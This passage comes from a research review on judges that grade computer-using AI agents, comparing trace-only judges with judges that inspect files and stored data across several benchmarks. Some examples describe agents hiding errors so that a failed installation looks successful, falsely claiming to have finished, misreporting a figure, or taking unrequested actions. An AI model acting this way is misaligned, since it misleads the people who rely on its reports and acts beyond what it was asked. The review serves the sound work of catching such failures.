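Lang and colleagues also ask whether a developer who knows exactly how the evaluator forms beliefs can correct for the missing information. The developer can do so in the NumPy example, where enough feedback determines what the evaluator values, but not in the CUDA example, where a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent had arranged to hide errors. Feedback cannot distinguish two accounts of what the evaluator values if the difference between them averages to the same number under every belief the evaluator might hold. In three of four simulated cases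 where ordinary training failed, correcting for the evaluator's limited view produced the best behaviour, though the researchers attributed one of these successes to luck.

These models are deliberately tiny and assume an idealised evaluator, so they show what can happen but not how often. Lang and colleagues suggest combining partial observations that are easy to collect with a few complete ones that are harder to collect, or letting evaluators question the agent about what they cannot see. Since then, judges for computer-using agents have begun to inspect the environment directly. In ProRe, one model decides what evidence would show whether the task was done, such as newly taken photos, and sends a second agent to look for it. The first model then compares what that agent found with what the trace suggested. In VAGEN, a single model does both jobs.

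### How often does the argument apply?

Collisions have to be common to lower a trace judge's accuracy much. If 90 of 100 runs have traces that settle the outcome, and the other ten end on the ambiguous export screen with the same 70–30 split, the best possible trace judge gets 97 right. Even if all 100 end on that screen, a judge can be right 98% of the time if the file is correct in 98% of runs. We can't infer these frequencies from the proof that some states look alike, and they will vary with the agent and the set of tasks. In Cui and colleagues' tests, removing all the tools for inspecting the machine lowered their judge's accuracy by about five or six points, far less than the Microsoft gap.

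A trace also contains more than its last screenshot. Yang and colleagues' argument about pixels applies to a single image, and they acknowledge that an agent can reveal a formula by selecting the cell or bring hidden rows into view by scrolling. If the agent does this during the run, the trace contains the evidence. The action log alone may be enough. If the agent typed a sum into cell B7, the judge doesn't need to infer the formula from the displayed total, but does need to know that B7 was selected when the typing began. Command output can be even more direct, as when an agent prints a file's contents after saving it. In the CUDA example, the command includes the instruction to divert the errors, so an evaluator who could read the commands as well as their output would notice it.

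The agent's habits therefore affect how well anyone can judge it from its trace. Two agents may export the same file and do the task equally well, but if only one reopens the file and scrolls to the end, only that agent's trace shows that the task was done.

Even when the evidence is in the trace, a judge may overlook it. An agreement rate doesn't distinguish this failure from one caused by missing evidence, but the remedies differ. A judge that overlooked a warning on screen 12 needs to read more carefully, while one that never had the file needs access to it. To tell the two failures apart, evaluators can give a careful person the whole trace, without the files, and see whether that person can reach the correct verdict. The Microsoft comparison did not include this step.

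*Towards Reliable VLM Judges* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language judges in a simple simulated grid world, where the researchers could control the evidence. An agent moves between rooms, opens doors and picks up objects, and the simulator determines whether each run succeeded. The judges received the goal, the actions and the same images of the run, either combined into one storyboard or as separate pictures. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, accepted 28% of the successful runs in storyboard form and 78% when the pictures were separate. Gemini 3 Flash was steadier, at 72% and 67%, while GPT-5.4 accepted only 6% in either format. A grid world is very different from an office desktop, but partial observability cannot explain GPT-4o's 50-point difference, because both formats contained the same evidence.

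## How much better do judges do when they can open the files?

In most published tests, judges became more accurate when they could inspect the machine an agent had used, typically by 4 to 15 percentage points. This gain is useful but much smaller than the 50 points that Jaye and colleagues reported from 11 runs. The larger tests also suggest that access helps little if the judge doesn't know where to look, and that part of the measured gain arises because the judges used for comparison saw very few screenshots.

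The idea of letting a judge open files started with software projects. Zhuge and Zhao's 2024 agent judge assessed coding agents, whose work is mostly in a single workspace that a judge can search and read. A desktop task can leave its result in a document, a browser profile, a mail program's settings or several of these at once, so the judge first has to find the evidence.

### One model, with and without tools

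Shi and colleagues came closest to repeating the Microsoft comparison, with about 30 times as many runs. They tested their judge, Interactive Reward Agent, on GUI-RewardBench, a set of 321 runs that two agents produced on an Ubuntu desktop. Success depends on a file the agent produced in 192 runs and on hidden state, such as a stored preference, in 89. In the other 40, the screen is normally enough to judge success. The set therefore favours a judge that can inspect files and hidden state. Only 50 runs took more than 20 steps.

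The judge has three kinds of tools for checking its list of conditions for success. System tools run commands and read files, application tools extract the contents of documents, spreadsheets and presentations, and screen tools click, type and scroll. Under its instructions, the judge should use commands or file tools for hidden state and click through the interface only as a last resort. With GPT-5.5 as the model, it averaged 2.3 tool calls per task, 83% of them plain commands, and hardly used the application tools. With the open-source Qwen3.6, it averaged 7.3 calls per task, about half of them on the screen.

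In one task, a user's Chrome browser always opened funbrain.com. The agent fixed the problem, but the settings page looked the same afterward. The judge with file access first searched for Chrome's files in a home directory that did not exist, then found the right one and confirmed that the preference files no longer mentioned the site. It also checked the browser policies and desktop shortcuts, which could have opened the page too. A judge that used the same model but saw only the screenshots gave the run 0.10 out of 1.

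All three models did better with the tools:

| Model | First and last screenshots only | With tools | Gain in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.5% | 86.9% | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.3% | 85.4% | 9.1 |
| Qwen3.6 | 78.8% | 85.0% | 6.2 |

For GPT-5.5 the gain is 27 more correct verdicts out of 321. Shi and colleagues break the results down by application, not by type of evidence, so the breakdown does not show directly whether the gain came from the file and hidden-state tasks. They report the clearest improvement in the VLC video player, the Thunderbird mail program and tasks that span several applications, where the evidence is often off the screen.

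Judging with tools took many more tokens, the units in which models process text and images. A GPT-5.5 judge used about 3,000 tokens per verdict with only the screenshots, compared with a median of 14,900 with tools. The mean with tools was much higher, at 59,500, because a few long inspections used far more than the rest.

The screenshot judge received only the first and last screens, so it lacked most of the trace as well as the files. It could not see a warning that appeared halfway through a run and then disappeared.

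The reference labels also changed during the experiment. The researchers replayed each run, let the judge inspect the machine, and only then ran the checker script that labelled the run. A replay can turn out differently from the original run, and an inspection can change the machine. The scripts counted 171 successes when older screenshot judges graded the 321 runs, but only 152 when the GPT-5.5 judge with tools did. That judge recognises failures more reliably than successes, so the change helped it a little. With the original 171 successes and the same recall and false-positive rate, its agreement with the labels would have been about 86%.

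Shi and colleagues also compared the judge with people on 100 new runs. The judge accepted 23 of the 29 runs that people called successful and none of the 71 they called failures. That is 94% agreement, with a kappa of 0.84. A judge that rejected every run would have reached 71% agreement. Five of the six errors were on LibreOffice documents, spreadsheets and presentations, the tasks most like the office work in the Microsoft comparison. Agreement on those 35 runs was 85.7%, with a kappa of 0.62. No screenshot judge graded the same 100 runs, so the result does not show how much the tools helped.

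The researchers attribute the judge's remaining errors mainly to misunderstanding what counted as success. One user asked an agent to mirror an image. The judge found the flip in the image editor's undo history and accepted the run, although the agent had not saved the picture. The judge also accepted Chrome's standard protection against unsafe sites when the checker script required enhanced protection. Opening another file would not have prevented either mistake.

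Some of the judge's supposed errors are debatable. In one case, a user asked for the "Solarized Dark" theme in the terminal, and the judge rejected the run because the colours did not match. The script accepted any dark theme, so the rejection counted as an error, but a user who wanted that theme might agree with the judge.

The judge's 80% pass mark also makes the verdict depend on how many conditions there are. A run that misses one of three conditions fails, but a run that misses one of six passes, even if the missed condition is essential.

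### Rules for what counts as evidence

Most judges let the model decide how much to trust each piece of evidence. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge from Google and the University of Hong Kong that follows fixed rules instead. It explores the machine before it lists the requirements. If a user asks an agent to save a note, for example, the judge first finds out where the application stores notes. It then treats that folder as a place to look for evidence, without adding it to the requirements.

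Each finding must cite a check the judge performed, and the surrounding software rejects any citation that matches no recorded check. The software also classes each source as "attested" or "asserted". A file's contents and a screenshot taken after an action are attested, because they record the state of the task. The agent's closing message is asserted, as is a screenshot taken just before the action that was supposed to change something. The judge can use asserted sources to decide where to look next, but not to establish that the agent met a requirement.

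On a live machine, the judge marks a requirement as met when one reading of stored data supports it, and as unmet only when two separate checks contradict it. If the evidence supports neither verdict, the judge can abstain. It may use only commands that read the machine, and the software compares the stored data before and after each check. This protects against the kind of shift in labels that occurred in GUI-RewardBench.

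The researchers tested the judge on AndroidWorld (phone apps), OSWorld, and ScienceBoard (scientific desktop software). They compared it with a judge that received the final screenshot and answered in one word, and with a script that a model wrote for each task and ran once. All three methods used Gemini 3 Flash.

| Benchmark | Judge | Agreement | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
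| AndroidWorld | Final screenshot | 78.4% | 69.7% | 15.4% |
| AndroidWorld | Generated script | 82.4% | 84.8% | 16.9% |
| AndroidWorld | VeriCUA | 90.5% | 87.9% | 7.7% |
| OSWorld | Final screenshot | 73.4% | 75.0% | 27.9% |
| OSWorld | Generated script | 75.9% | 78.1% | 25.9% |
| OSWorld | VeriCUA | 79.5% | 71.3% | 13.9% |
| ScienceBoard | Final screenshot | 71.6% | 60.0% | 24.8% |
| ScienceBoard | Generated script | 76.9% | 72.5% | 21.7% |
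| ScienceBoard | VeriCUA | 86.4% | 60.0% | 5.4% |

VeriCUA agreed with the labels most often on every benchmark and wrongly accepted the fewest failures, but on OSWorld it recognised fewer successes than the screenshot judge. Abstentions count as rejections in the table, and VeriCUA abstained on 22% of the OSWorld runs. When it did decide, it was right 88.7% of the time on OSWorld, 95.1% on AndroidWorld and 91.6% on ScienceBoard. This caution is useful for collecting a clean set of successful runs for training, but less suitable for estimating how often an agent succeeds.

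On ScienceBoard the agent succeeded in 23.7% of runs, so a judge that rejected everything would have been right 76.3% of the time. The screenshot judge scored below that, and the generated scripts scored barely above it.

The scripts did poorly there despite having full access to the machine. The model wrote them without first exploring the application. Sun and colleagues found that such scripts could look for saved data in the wrong place. On ScienceBoard, the scripts rarely caught an agent that falsely reported it had finished.

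Stored data helped VeriCUA avoid both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections. In one AndroidWorld run, the user asked for one video and the agent recorded three clips. Both simpler judges accepted the run, but VeriCUA found the extra clips in the phone's media store and rejected it. In another run, the agent built a playback queue in the right order, but only the app's database showed the order. Both simpler judges rejected that run, and VeriCUA accepted it.

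On AndroidWorld, VeriCUA decided 82% of the runs and agreed with the labels 90.5% of the time. Without its code tools, it decided only 45% and agreed 77.0% of the time. Every additional correct decision it made with the tools relied on a file or an app's stored data. Both versions wrongly accepted three of 41 failures.

That 13.5-point difference probably overstates the value of reading files, because the version without code had few other ways to investigate. It could view the current screen but not click through to another page, and VeriCUA's rules normally allow screen readings only as support for other evidence. When that version did decide, it was right 87.9% of the time.

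### Knowing where to look

A judge that searches badly can miss the evidence of success and wrongly conclude that the agent failed, as the generated scripts show. Dai and colleagues observed the same problem when they added the parts of their phone judge, ProRe, one at a time. Without any inspection, the judge agreed with the benchmark's labels on 88.8% of AndroidWorld runs. They then let a second agent look around the phone, guided only by a generic question about which states would show success. Agreement rose by only 0.7 points, because wrong acceptances fell from 7.7% to 2.6% of all runs but wrong rejections rose from 3.4% to 7.9%.

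Having a reasoning model choose specific things to check raised agreement to 91.4%, but wrong rejections fell only to 6.9%. When the model also compared structured claims from the trace with claims from the inspection, wrong rejections returned to 3.4% and agreement rose to 93.1%. Repeated rounds of checking raised agreement to 94.8%. Agreement also depended on the inspecting agent's ability. It was 85.7% when a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, did the inspection, which is lower than with no inspection.

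Shi and colleagues saw a similar effect when they gave their models only screen tools and no list of conditions. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 did better than with the two screenshots alone. Qwen3.6 accepted fewer failures, but its recall dropped sharply. The full system, which checks one condition at a time and can run commands, reversed the drop.

A different paper also called *VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trained a judge to plan its checks. The judge reads the actions and most recent screenshots, writes a list of checks and decides whether it needs more evidence. If it does, a second model, the probe, clicks through the live interface and reports back. In training, a correct verdict scored 1.0 without the probe and 0.7 with it, while a wrong verdict scored −0.7 without the probe and −0.3 with it. This scoring favored using the probe when the judge's initial verdict was likely to be wrong,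 and skipping it otherwise.

On 414 OSWorld runs, the trained judge agreed with the labels 74.1% of the time without the probe and 82.0% of the time when it could use the probe for up to two rounds. Most of the gain came from the first round. The judge, its training and the recorded evidence were the same in both conditions, so this comparison isolates the value of inspection better than one between two differently built judges. The gain still slightly overstates that value, because the judge could also answer "uncertain", which was scored as wrong, and it had no way to resolve uncertain cases without the probe.

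In one example from Wang and colleagues, the task was to disable the Presenter Console in LibreOffice. The trained judge gave the probe the condition to verify and the setting's location under Tools > Options, and the probe found the setting in two steps. When given only the condition, the probe searched for nine steps and never found it. In another task, the user wanted notes on every slide. An untrained GPT-5.4 judge requested a comparison of all the slides and reached no verdict, while the trained judge searched for a single slide without notes, which was enough to prove failure.

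The researchers examined 33 OSWorld runs in which the trace lacked the decisive evidence but the interface could still reveal it. They do not say whether these were all such runs. If so, such runs made up 8% of the 414, close to the gain from probing.

Training mattered most for small models. The trained judge has about 4 billion parameters, and on OSWorld it did about as well as an untrained GPT-5.4, which scored 81.9% with the same probe. Without training, the small model scored 73.7%. Wang and colleagues also ran VAGEN, Cui and colleagues' judge that can inspect the machine, on the small model. It scored 65.3%, while a trace judge built on the same model scored 71.5%. The trace judge had the advantage of a majority vote over four verdicts, but the result suggests that access to the machine may not help a model that cannot use it well.

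### Separating the files from everything else

A judge with access to the machine usually differs from one without it in other ways too. It may see more screenshots, use more computation and follow a more careful procedure. Cui and colleagues compared many judges on the same OSWorld runs with the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and corrected the labels by hand, which makes it possible to separate the effects of some of these differences.

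The number of screenshots made a large difference to the judges' accuracy. On runs by a Claude agent, a judge with only the final screenshot agreed with the corrected labels 73.8% of the time. Agreement rose to 83.7% with the last 15 screenshots, and the full action history raised it to 84.7%. VAGEN, which could also inspect the machine, reached 92.9%. Showing the judge more of the trace therefore accounted for more than half of VAGEN's 19-point lead over the weakest judge. On runs by a weaker agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, the final-screenshot judge scored 79.8%, the best trace judge 86.7% and VAGEN 93.4%, so the additional screenshots accounted for about half of the difference.

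Shi and colleagues gave their screenshot judge two images, and Sun and colleagues gave theirs one. Their comparisons show how much a whole inspection system improves on a very simple judge, but they probably overstate how much it would improve on a judge that had read the trace properly.

VAGEN's advantage depended on its tools for inspecting the machine. Without them, it agreed with the original script labels on 78.5% of the Claude agent's runs, almost the same as the best trace judge's 78.1%. Its step-by-step procedure therefore gave little benefit without new evidence to examine.

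Reading files with code accounted for only a small part of this improvement. When Cui and colleagues removed VAGEN's command and Python tools but let it keep operating the screen, agreement fell by about one point for the Claude agent and half a point for the weaker one. When they removed screen operation and kept the code tools, agreement fell by about four points for both. A judge that can operate the screen can often find the same information without code, for instance by opening a spreadsheet in LibreOffice or navigating to a settings page. Sun and colleagues' judge could not operate the screen on AndroidWorld, which helps explain why code helped so much more there.

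Extra computation is a weaker explanation for VAGEN's gain. VAGEN used about 12 images per run on average, fewer than the roughly 14 used by a leading trace judge, though it wrote more text, at about 1,200 tokens compared with 830. Sun and colleagues also gave a simple trace judge ten attempts instead of one, which raised its accuracy from 82.2% to 83.5% on the 1,019 human-labelled runs in the OSReward collection. Repeating a judgment seems to add little, though a judge may make better use of extra computation if it can choose what to examine.

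The labels could also favour judges that can open the files, because most of these studies treat a checker script's verdict as correct, and the script reads the same files and databases. On AndroidWorld, VeriCUA could read every data store that the benchmark's checker could. If the script checked only a saved setting and missed some other fault, a judge that read the same setting would make the same mistake and be marked correct.

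By contrast, Cui and colleagues' corrections all changed failures to successes. Two annotators checked the runs that the scripts had failed, and the researchers changed a label when both agreed that the script was wrong. This happened in 34 of the Claude agent's runs. A check of every run the scripts had passed found no errors. In one corrected run, the agent had to identify a photo of Mount Hua and name the file after it. It chose "Mount Huashan.jpg", which was not on the script's list of accepted names. In another, the agent changed Chrome's language to Korean with a command instead of through the menus, and the script failed the run.

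Correcting the labels raised VAGEN's lead over the best trace judge from 5.0 to 8.2 points on the Claude agent's runs, and from 6.1 to 6.7 points on the weaker agent's. The original labels understated the benefit because the faulty scripts counted some of VAGEN's correct acceptances as mistakes. Sun and colleagues found the same problem on OSWorld, where the official checker had wrongly failed about 18 of the 28 runs that appeared to be their judge's false positives. Correcting only those labels would raise the judge's agreement from 79.5% to about 84%, though the screenshot judge's score might also rise after a similar check.

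### Do better verdicts produce better agents?

Another way to test these judges is to see how well an agent learns from their verdicts. Shi and colleagues trained an agent on OSWorld tasks, and it then completed 34.9% of the benchmark's tasks when checker scripts had graded its training and 34.0% when their judge had. When the agent trained instead on automatically generated tasks that had no scripts, with the judge grading them, it completed 33.5% of the benchmark. The judge therefore worked nearly as well as the scripts for training, but the researchers did not train an agent with a screenshot judge, so the experiment does not show whether access to the machine was necessary.

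Cui and colleagues compared judges by training UI-TARS-1.5-7B on 6,000 synthetic tasks and changing only the source of the reward. The agent scored 22.4% on OSWorld-Verified before training and 34.3% after training with VAGEN's verdicts. ProRe, which also inspects the machine, gave the next best result, 30.5%. The trace judges also improved the agent, but by less.

Wang and colleagues found a smaller effect. They measured the share of 280 tasks that an agent solved at least once in four attempts. That share rose from 43.9% before training to 45.4% with a trace judge and 47.1% with their trained judge. The difference between the two judges is five tasks.

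Their judge inspected the machine in only 4.3% of the training runs. In the rest, it either decided from the recorded actions and recent screenshots or failed to start an inspection. Across all of training, its verdicts agreed with the checker scripts 81.4% of the time. Inspection can therefore be reserved for doubtful cases, which makes it more practical in training that involves thousands of runs.

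### Why was the first gap so much larger?

The table sets the main comparisons side by side. Where a study tested several trace judges, it shows the best one.

| Study and runs | What the trace judge saw | Trace judge | Judge with access | Gain in points |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Shi and colleagues, Ubuntu, GPT-5.5 | First and last screens | 78.5% | 86.9% | 8.4 |
| Sun and colleagues, AndroidWorld | Last screen | 78.4% | 90.5% | 12.1 |
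| Sun and colleagues, OSWorld | Last screen | 73.4% | 79.5% | 6.1 |
| Sun and colleagues, ScienceBoard | Last screen | 71.6% | 86.4% | 14.8 |
| Cui and colleagues, Claude agent | Last 15 screens and all actions | 84.7% | 92.9% | 8.2 |
| Cui and colleagues, UI-TARS agent | Last 15 screens | 86.7% | 93.4% | 6.7 |
| Wang and colleagues, OSWorld | Recent screens and all actions | 74.1% | 82.0% | 7.9 |
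| Dai and colleagues, phone agents | Full trace | 88.4% | 93.7% | 5.3 |
| Dai and colleagues, OSWorld | Varied by judge | 88.0% | 92.0% | 4.0 |

The last row comes from a pilot with 100 tasks, so its gain is only four runs. Dai and colleagues also tried 46 browser tasks, where access raised agreement from 87.0% to 93.5%, a gain of three runs. The rows use different agents, tasks and labels, so the size of each gain is more informative than a ranking of the judges.

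The Microsoft artifact judge, at about 90%, is in line with the other judges with access. The trace judge's 40% is unusually low. Trace judges in the table score between 72% and 88%, including several that saw only one or two screenshots.

Bad luck in a small sample is unlikely to explain all of this. A trace judge that was right 79% of the time would get five or fewer of 11 verdicts right in only about 1.5% of samples, and four or fewer in about 0.3%. The 11 Microsoft runs may have been unusually hard to judge from the screen, or the trace judge may have been poor.

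A poor trace judge can score that low. One of the older judges Shi and colleagues tested, from a system called WebRL, correctly rejected all 150 failed runs but accepted only one of the 171 successful ones, so its overall agreement was 47%. Shi and colleagues suggest that its design for web tasks may have contributed. When Cui and colleagues rebuilt the WebRL judge with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gave it the final screenshot and the complete list of actions, it agreed with their corrected labels 79.8% of the time. Neither version opened a file, yet the 33-point difference between them is larger than any gain from access in the table, although the runs and labels also differed.

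## Can a well-built judge succeed with the trace alone?

A trace judge's labels can differ from people's more than half the time, even when the people also saw only the trace. Rosset and colleagues had outside annotators label 106 recorded runs of Fara-7B, a small web agent. The WebVoyager judge, running on GPT-4o, matched the annotators' final labels on 48% of the runs. The team's own judge, the Universal Verifier, matched them on 88% using the same recordings.

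Neither judge opened a file, yet the 40-point difference between them is almost as large as the one in Microsoft's 11-run comparison. Part of the difference came from a newer model and from labels that the annotators revised after reading the verifier's reasoning. Even so, it suggests that a badly designed judge could account for much of a low score like 40%.

### How the Universal Verifier reads a run

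Rosset and colleagues built the verifier on four principles. Its criteria are specific and do not overlap, it scores process and outcome separately, it distinguishes failures the agent could control from those it could not, and it takes every screenshot into account.

The verifier starts by writing a rubric, a list of scored criteria, from the task alone. Earlier versions, which wrote and scored the criteria in one step, tailored them to what the agent had done and invented requirements. One user asked for a concert in Nashville on Eventbrite and songs by its performers on Spotify, but the rubric also required ticket information and links. The run scored 5 of 9 points and failed. Under a rubric limited to the request, it scored 5 of 6 and passed. The verifier also scores each criterion independently, so an agent that picks the wrong neighbourhood loses points for that mistake but not for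 then searching for hotels there. Rosset and colleagues credit better rubrics with about half of the verifier's gains in kappa.

The process score measures how well the agent worked, while the outcome verdict records whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. An agent that finds the right product but is blocked by a login wall can get full process credit and still fail on outcome, because the user has no product. Obstacles such as sold-out items don't lower the process score, but avoidable mistakes such as giving up after one attempt do.

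The verifier handles long runs by rating each screenshot's relevance to each criterion and keeping the few most relevant per criterion. WebJudge rates screenshots for relevance to the task as a whole, so several images of one step can crowd out the only image of another. In a typical run with 47 screenshots and three criteria, the verifier selected ten screenshots and made 65 model calls.

It then scores the rubric twice, once from the agent's actions and text and once with the images, and looks for discrepancies. In one run, the agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a standard score by 6.2%, but the abstract on the screen gave 2.8%. In a separate pass, it checks for actions the user didn't request, such as adding a car part to the cart when the user only wanted to compare shipping costs.

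The verifier's development is evidence that design matters. Over three weeks and 32 experiments, its kappa with human labels rose from near zero to about 0.7 on the same recordings of 140 in-house runs. The researchers tuned it on those runs, so the 106 outside runs are a fairer test.

### How much came from the model?

Rosset and colleagues report false-positive rates of at least 45% for WebVoyager and 22% for WebJudge, compared with nearly zero for their verifier. The two older judges ran on older models, GPT-4o and o4-mini, while the verifier used GPT-5.2. The researchers also tested the older judges on GPT-5.2:

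| Judge and model | Agreement, in-house runs | Recall | False-positive rate | Agreement, outside runs | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 67% | 76% | 45% | 48% | 88% | 60% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 70% | 56% | 10% | 74% | 82% | 28% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 72% | 67% | 22% | 64% | 88% | 40% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 64% | 43% | 7% | 74% | 71% | 26% |
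| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 81% | 68% | 1% | 88% | 69% | 8% |

On the outside runs, the newer model accounts for 26 points of the 40-point gap between WebVoyager and the Universal Verifier. On the in-house runs, it mostly made the older judges stricter, so they accepted fewer failures but also fewer successes.

Rosset and colleagues conclude that their verifier's advantage comes from its design and not the model. The agreement figures partly support this. Among judges running on the same model, the verifier's design raised agreement by 11 to 17 points, more than access to the machine did in most of the studies that tested it. But the verifier also needed a strong model to reach its near-zero false-positive rate. When GPT-4o wrote and scored the rubrics, the verifier wrongly accepted 36% of the failed in-house runs.

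### Agreement with people, before and after persuasion

The researchers also claim that the verifier agrees with people as often as people agree with each other. The outside annotators labelled each run twice, first without seeing the verifier's verdict and then after reading it and the reasoning behind it. The headline kappa of 0.58 uses the second set of labels.

In the first round, two annotators agreed on 79.6% of runs, with a kappa of 0.57. The verifier agreed with their combined labels on 79% of runs, but its kappa was 0.39 because it accepted just 38% of the runs labeled successful. The claim therefore holds for raw agreement on the independent labels but not for kappa.

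After reading the verifier's reasoning, the annotators changed 34 outcome judgements, about one in six. Thirty-one changed from success to failure, and all but one of the 34 moved towards the verifier's verdict. Many of these changes may have corrected real mistakes. In one task, the user wanted the cheapest certified pre-owned Porsche 911 that met several conditions. The agent set the filters correctly, so an annotator trusted its choice, but the verifier found a cheaper car that the annotator had missed in the on-screen results.

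But people may also defer to a detailed argument, and the experiment cannot distinguish this from correcting a real mistake. A second check supports the view that people miss visible errors. An expert re-examined 30 runs that annotators for AgentRewardBench, the 2025 benchmark of web-agent judges, had called successful, and rejected eight. In one, the agent had to find an item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it chose one with a mobile screenshot.

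### Breaking the trace into smaller pieces

Nam, Cho and colleagues (2026) ran the cleanest experiment on judge design in *EVIDENT*, a benchmark of 220 tasks on English and Korean websites. They kept the judge model and the runs the same and changed only how the judge received the screenshots.

In this method, the model first transcribes each screenshot separately, noting visible text, icons, colours and the contents of photos. It then matches those notes to the claims in the agent's answer and to a human-written list of facts the agent had to check, and decides whether the notes support each item. For runs grouped by length, agreement with human labels ranged from 89% to 97%. Agreement was 64% to 72% when the same model received the whole run as reduced images, and 58% to 63% when it received the images in groups of eight.

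The low figures look worse than they would for a pass-or-fail judge because this judge had to choose among four labels: outright failure, a fully supported answer, an answer that went beyond the evidence, and an answer whose required evidence the agent never saw. In an example of the last kind, a user with no technical background asked for a beginner's data-analytics certificate on Coursera. The agent waited on the home page and recommended a real Google certificate without searching. The recommendation was plausible, but the agent had not checked that the course was suitable for beginners.

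Transcription can also lose evidence. In one furniture recommendation, the agent described a round tabletop and slim legs, which were visible in a product photo. The transcribed notes left out those details, so all three judge models tested failed to recognise that the answer was fully supported.

*GUIDE* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge in which a model splits the list of actions into subtasks, judges each one with its own screenshots, and combines the findings. On 932 runs from an e-commerce company, this judge agreed with human labels 95.8% of the time, compared with 90.5% for WebJudge and 85.6% for a single request covering the whole run. When the researchers skipped the division but kept the detailed instructions meant for subtasks, agreement fell to 74.1%, below that of the plain single request. They attribute most of the remaining errors to missing business knowledge,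 such as what counts as a finished order.

Judging a run in smaller pieces helps only if the judge combines the results well. When Zhai and colleagues replaced the final summary with a rule that failed any run with an unsuccessful subtask, agreement dropped to 87.4%, mainly because agents sometimes recover from a mistake. In *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents, a judge that assessed each step separately was too lenient and agreed with people less often than one that read the whole run.

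Sun and colleagues' VeriCUA judge can read stored data on a live machine, but they also applied it to recordings alone. In a long desktop run, the other judges accepted the finished export, but VeriCUA found a preview frame with the text at the top of the image instead of the centre. In a phone run, two of three judges accepted the agent's choice of park, although a map 18 steps before the end showed a closer one.

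### A test built from swapped instructions

*AGENTHORIZON* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these tests and the hardest for the judges. Each of its 1,373 items pairs an instruction with a recording of desktop work on Windows, Linux or macOS. People made the recordings, which total 166 hours. The median item has 121 steps, and most items involve two applications.

For each pair of items, an annotator wrote two similar instructions that differed in an important requirement, then recorded themselves carrying out each one. A recording is a candidate success when paired with its own instruction and a failure when paired with the other, even though the work looks competent and complete. In one item, the instruction calls for a logo with a triangular accent, but the person draws a pentagon, recolours it and exports the design.

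Reviewers then checked the items and kept all 850 failures but only 523 of the 850 candidate successes, because they could not resolve their concerns about the other 327. The researchers set aside 162 items for developing judges and divided the rest by difficulty. Three open models judged each item eight times, and items with at most 18 correct verdicts out of 24 went into the hard set of 528.

The main score is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes a judge accepts and the share of failures it rejects. A judge that always gives the same verdict scores 50%. The best judge on the hard set, GPT-5.5 working through OpenAI's Codex software, scored 80.9% there and 92.6% on the easier set.

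A direct judge received the screenshots and actions in a single request, while a judge with tools could search the action log and choose which screenshots to open. Both were limited to the recording and could not open the logo file or query the application that made it, so any gain from the tools came from reading the same trace differently.

| Model | Direct, hard set | With tools, hard set | Average screenshots opened with tools |
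|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 68.6% | 80.9% | 11.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.4% | 77.7% | 30.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 66.5% | 69.2% | 8.4 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 77.6% | 70.4% | 6.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | 69.5% | 64.6% | 5.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 60.1% | 46.8% | 1.0 |

Tools raised GPT-5.5's score by 12.3 points and lowered Qwen 3.6 27B's by 7.2. One reason may be that Qwen stopped looking at evidence too soon when it could choose what to open. Averaged over all items, it opened six screenshots (last column) from recordings that typically had more than a hundred, while its direct version received all of them. Gemma opened an average of one.

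GPT-5.5's gain may not come only from better searching. To fit a recording into one request, the researchers reduced each screenshot to 512 by 332 pixels, which can make small text unreadable. With tools, the model opened the stored screenshots one at a time. Lù and colleagues caution that the two conditions differ in several such ways, so the result does not isolate the effect of any one difference.

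The software around the model also mattered. On the same recordings, Qwen 3.6 27B scored 71.6% in Codex, 70.4% in OpenCode and 51.2% in OpenHands.

In another test, a judge given the instruction and only the final screenshot scored 49.1%, no better than guessing. With the instruction and the action log but no screenshots, it scored 57.7%. Several comparisons between trace judges and judges with access to the machine gave the trace judge only one or two screenshots, so it would have done little better than guessing on these tasks.

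Some of the judges' errors were failures to weigh visible evidence. In a task involving Trello and Slack, the recording shows an unrequested post to a company-wide channel. Claude Opus 4.7 accepted the run, while GPT-5.5 rejected it. Access to the machine would have been more useful in another case. Opus rejected a correct run because it believed that a copy of a code repository was in the wrong folder, which it could have checked by listing the folder's contents.

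### What did the people who wrote the labels see?

A trace judge can agree closely with people and still be wrong, because the people may have lacked the same evidence as the judge. In the example of 100 runs that end on the same "Export complete" screen, annotators and a judge who all accept every run would agree 100% of the time but be wrong about the 30 bad files. The theoretical ceiling on a trace judge's accuracy therefore doesn't limit its agreement with people who also saw only the trace.

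This objection applies most strongly to *WindowsWorld* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 181 office and technical tasks on Windows, most of which use several applications. Its trace judge, Qwen3-VL-Plus, decides whether a run succeeded and which of about five checkpoints it passed. The researchers compared the judge with two annotators on 100 tasks. Kappa was 0.87 for the 518 checkpoints and 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 0.95) for the final verdicts.

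Those are among the highest figures for any trace judge on desktop work, but the annotators also graded from the trace. In one task, the agent must format a file called config.json and save it, and it succeeds only if the saved file contains valid, correctly indented text. Neither the judge nor the annotators opened such files, although Li and colleagues could have done so on the virtual machines where the tasks ran. The disagreements they describe involve windows that covered the relevant part of the screen or that the agent had minimised. The judge and the annotators would probably have agreed about a file that looked fine on the screen but was wrong on disk.

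The other studies differ in how much this matters:

| Study | Evidence behind the labels | Could success depend on something off the screen? |
|---|---|---|
| Rosset and colleagues, live websites | The trace, then also the judge's reasoning | Sometimes, as with a booking record |
| Nam and colleagues, live websites | The trace | No, for whether the evidence supports the answer |
| Li and colleagues, Windows | The trace | Often, as with saved files |
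| Lù and colleagues, desktop | The recording, and which instruction the person had followed | Sometimes, as with exported designs |

Trace-only labels are appropriate for EVIDENT because it tests whether the agent saw enough to support its answer, and the trace contains everything the agent saw. EVIDENT therefore cannot show how well a judge would do when success depends on hidden state.

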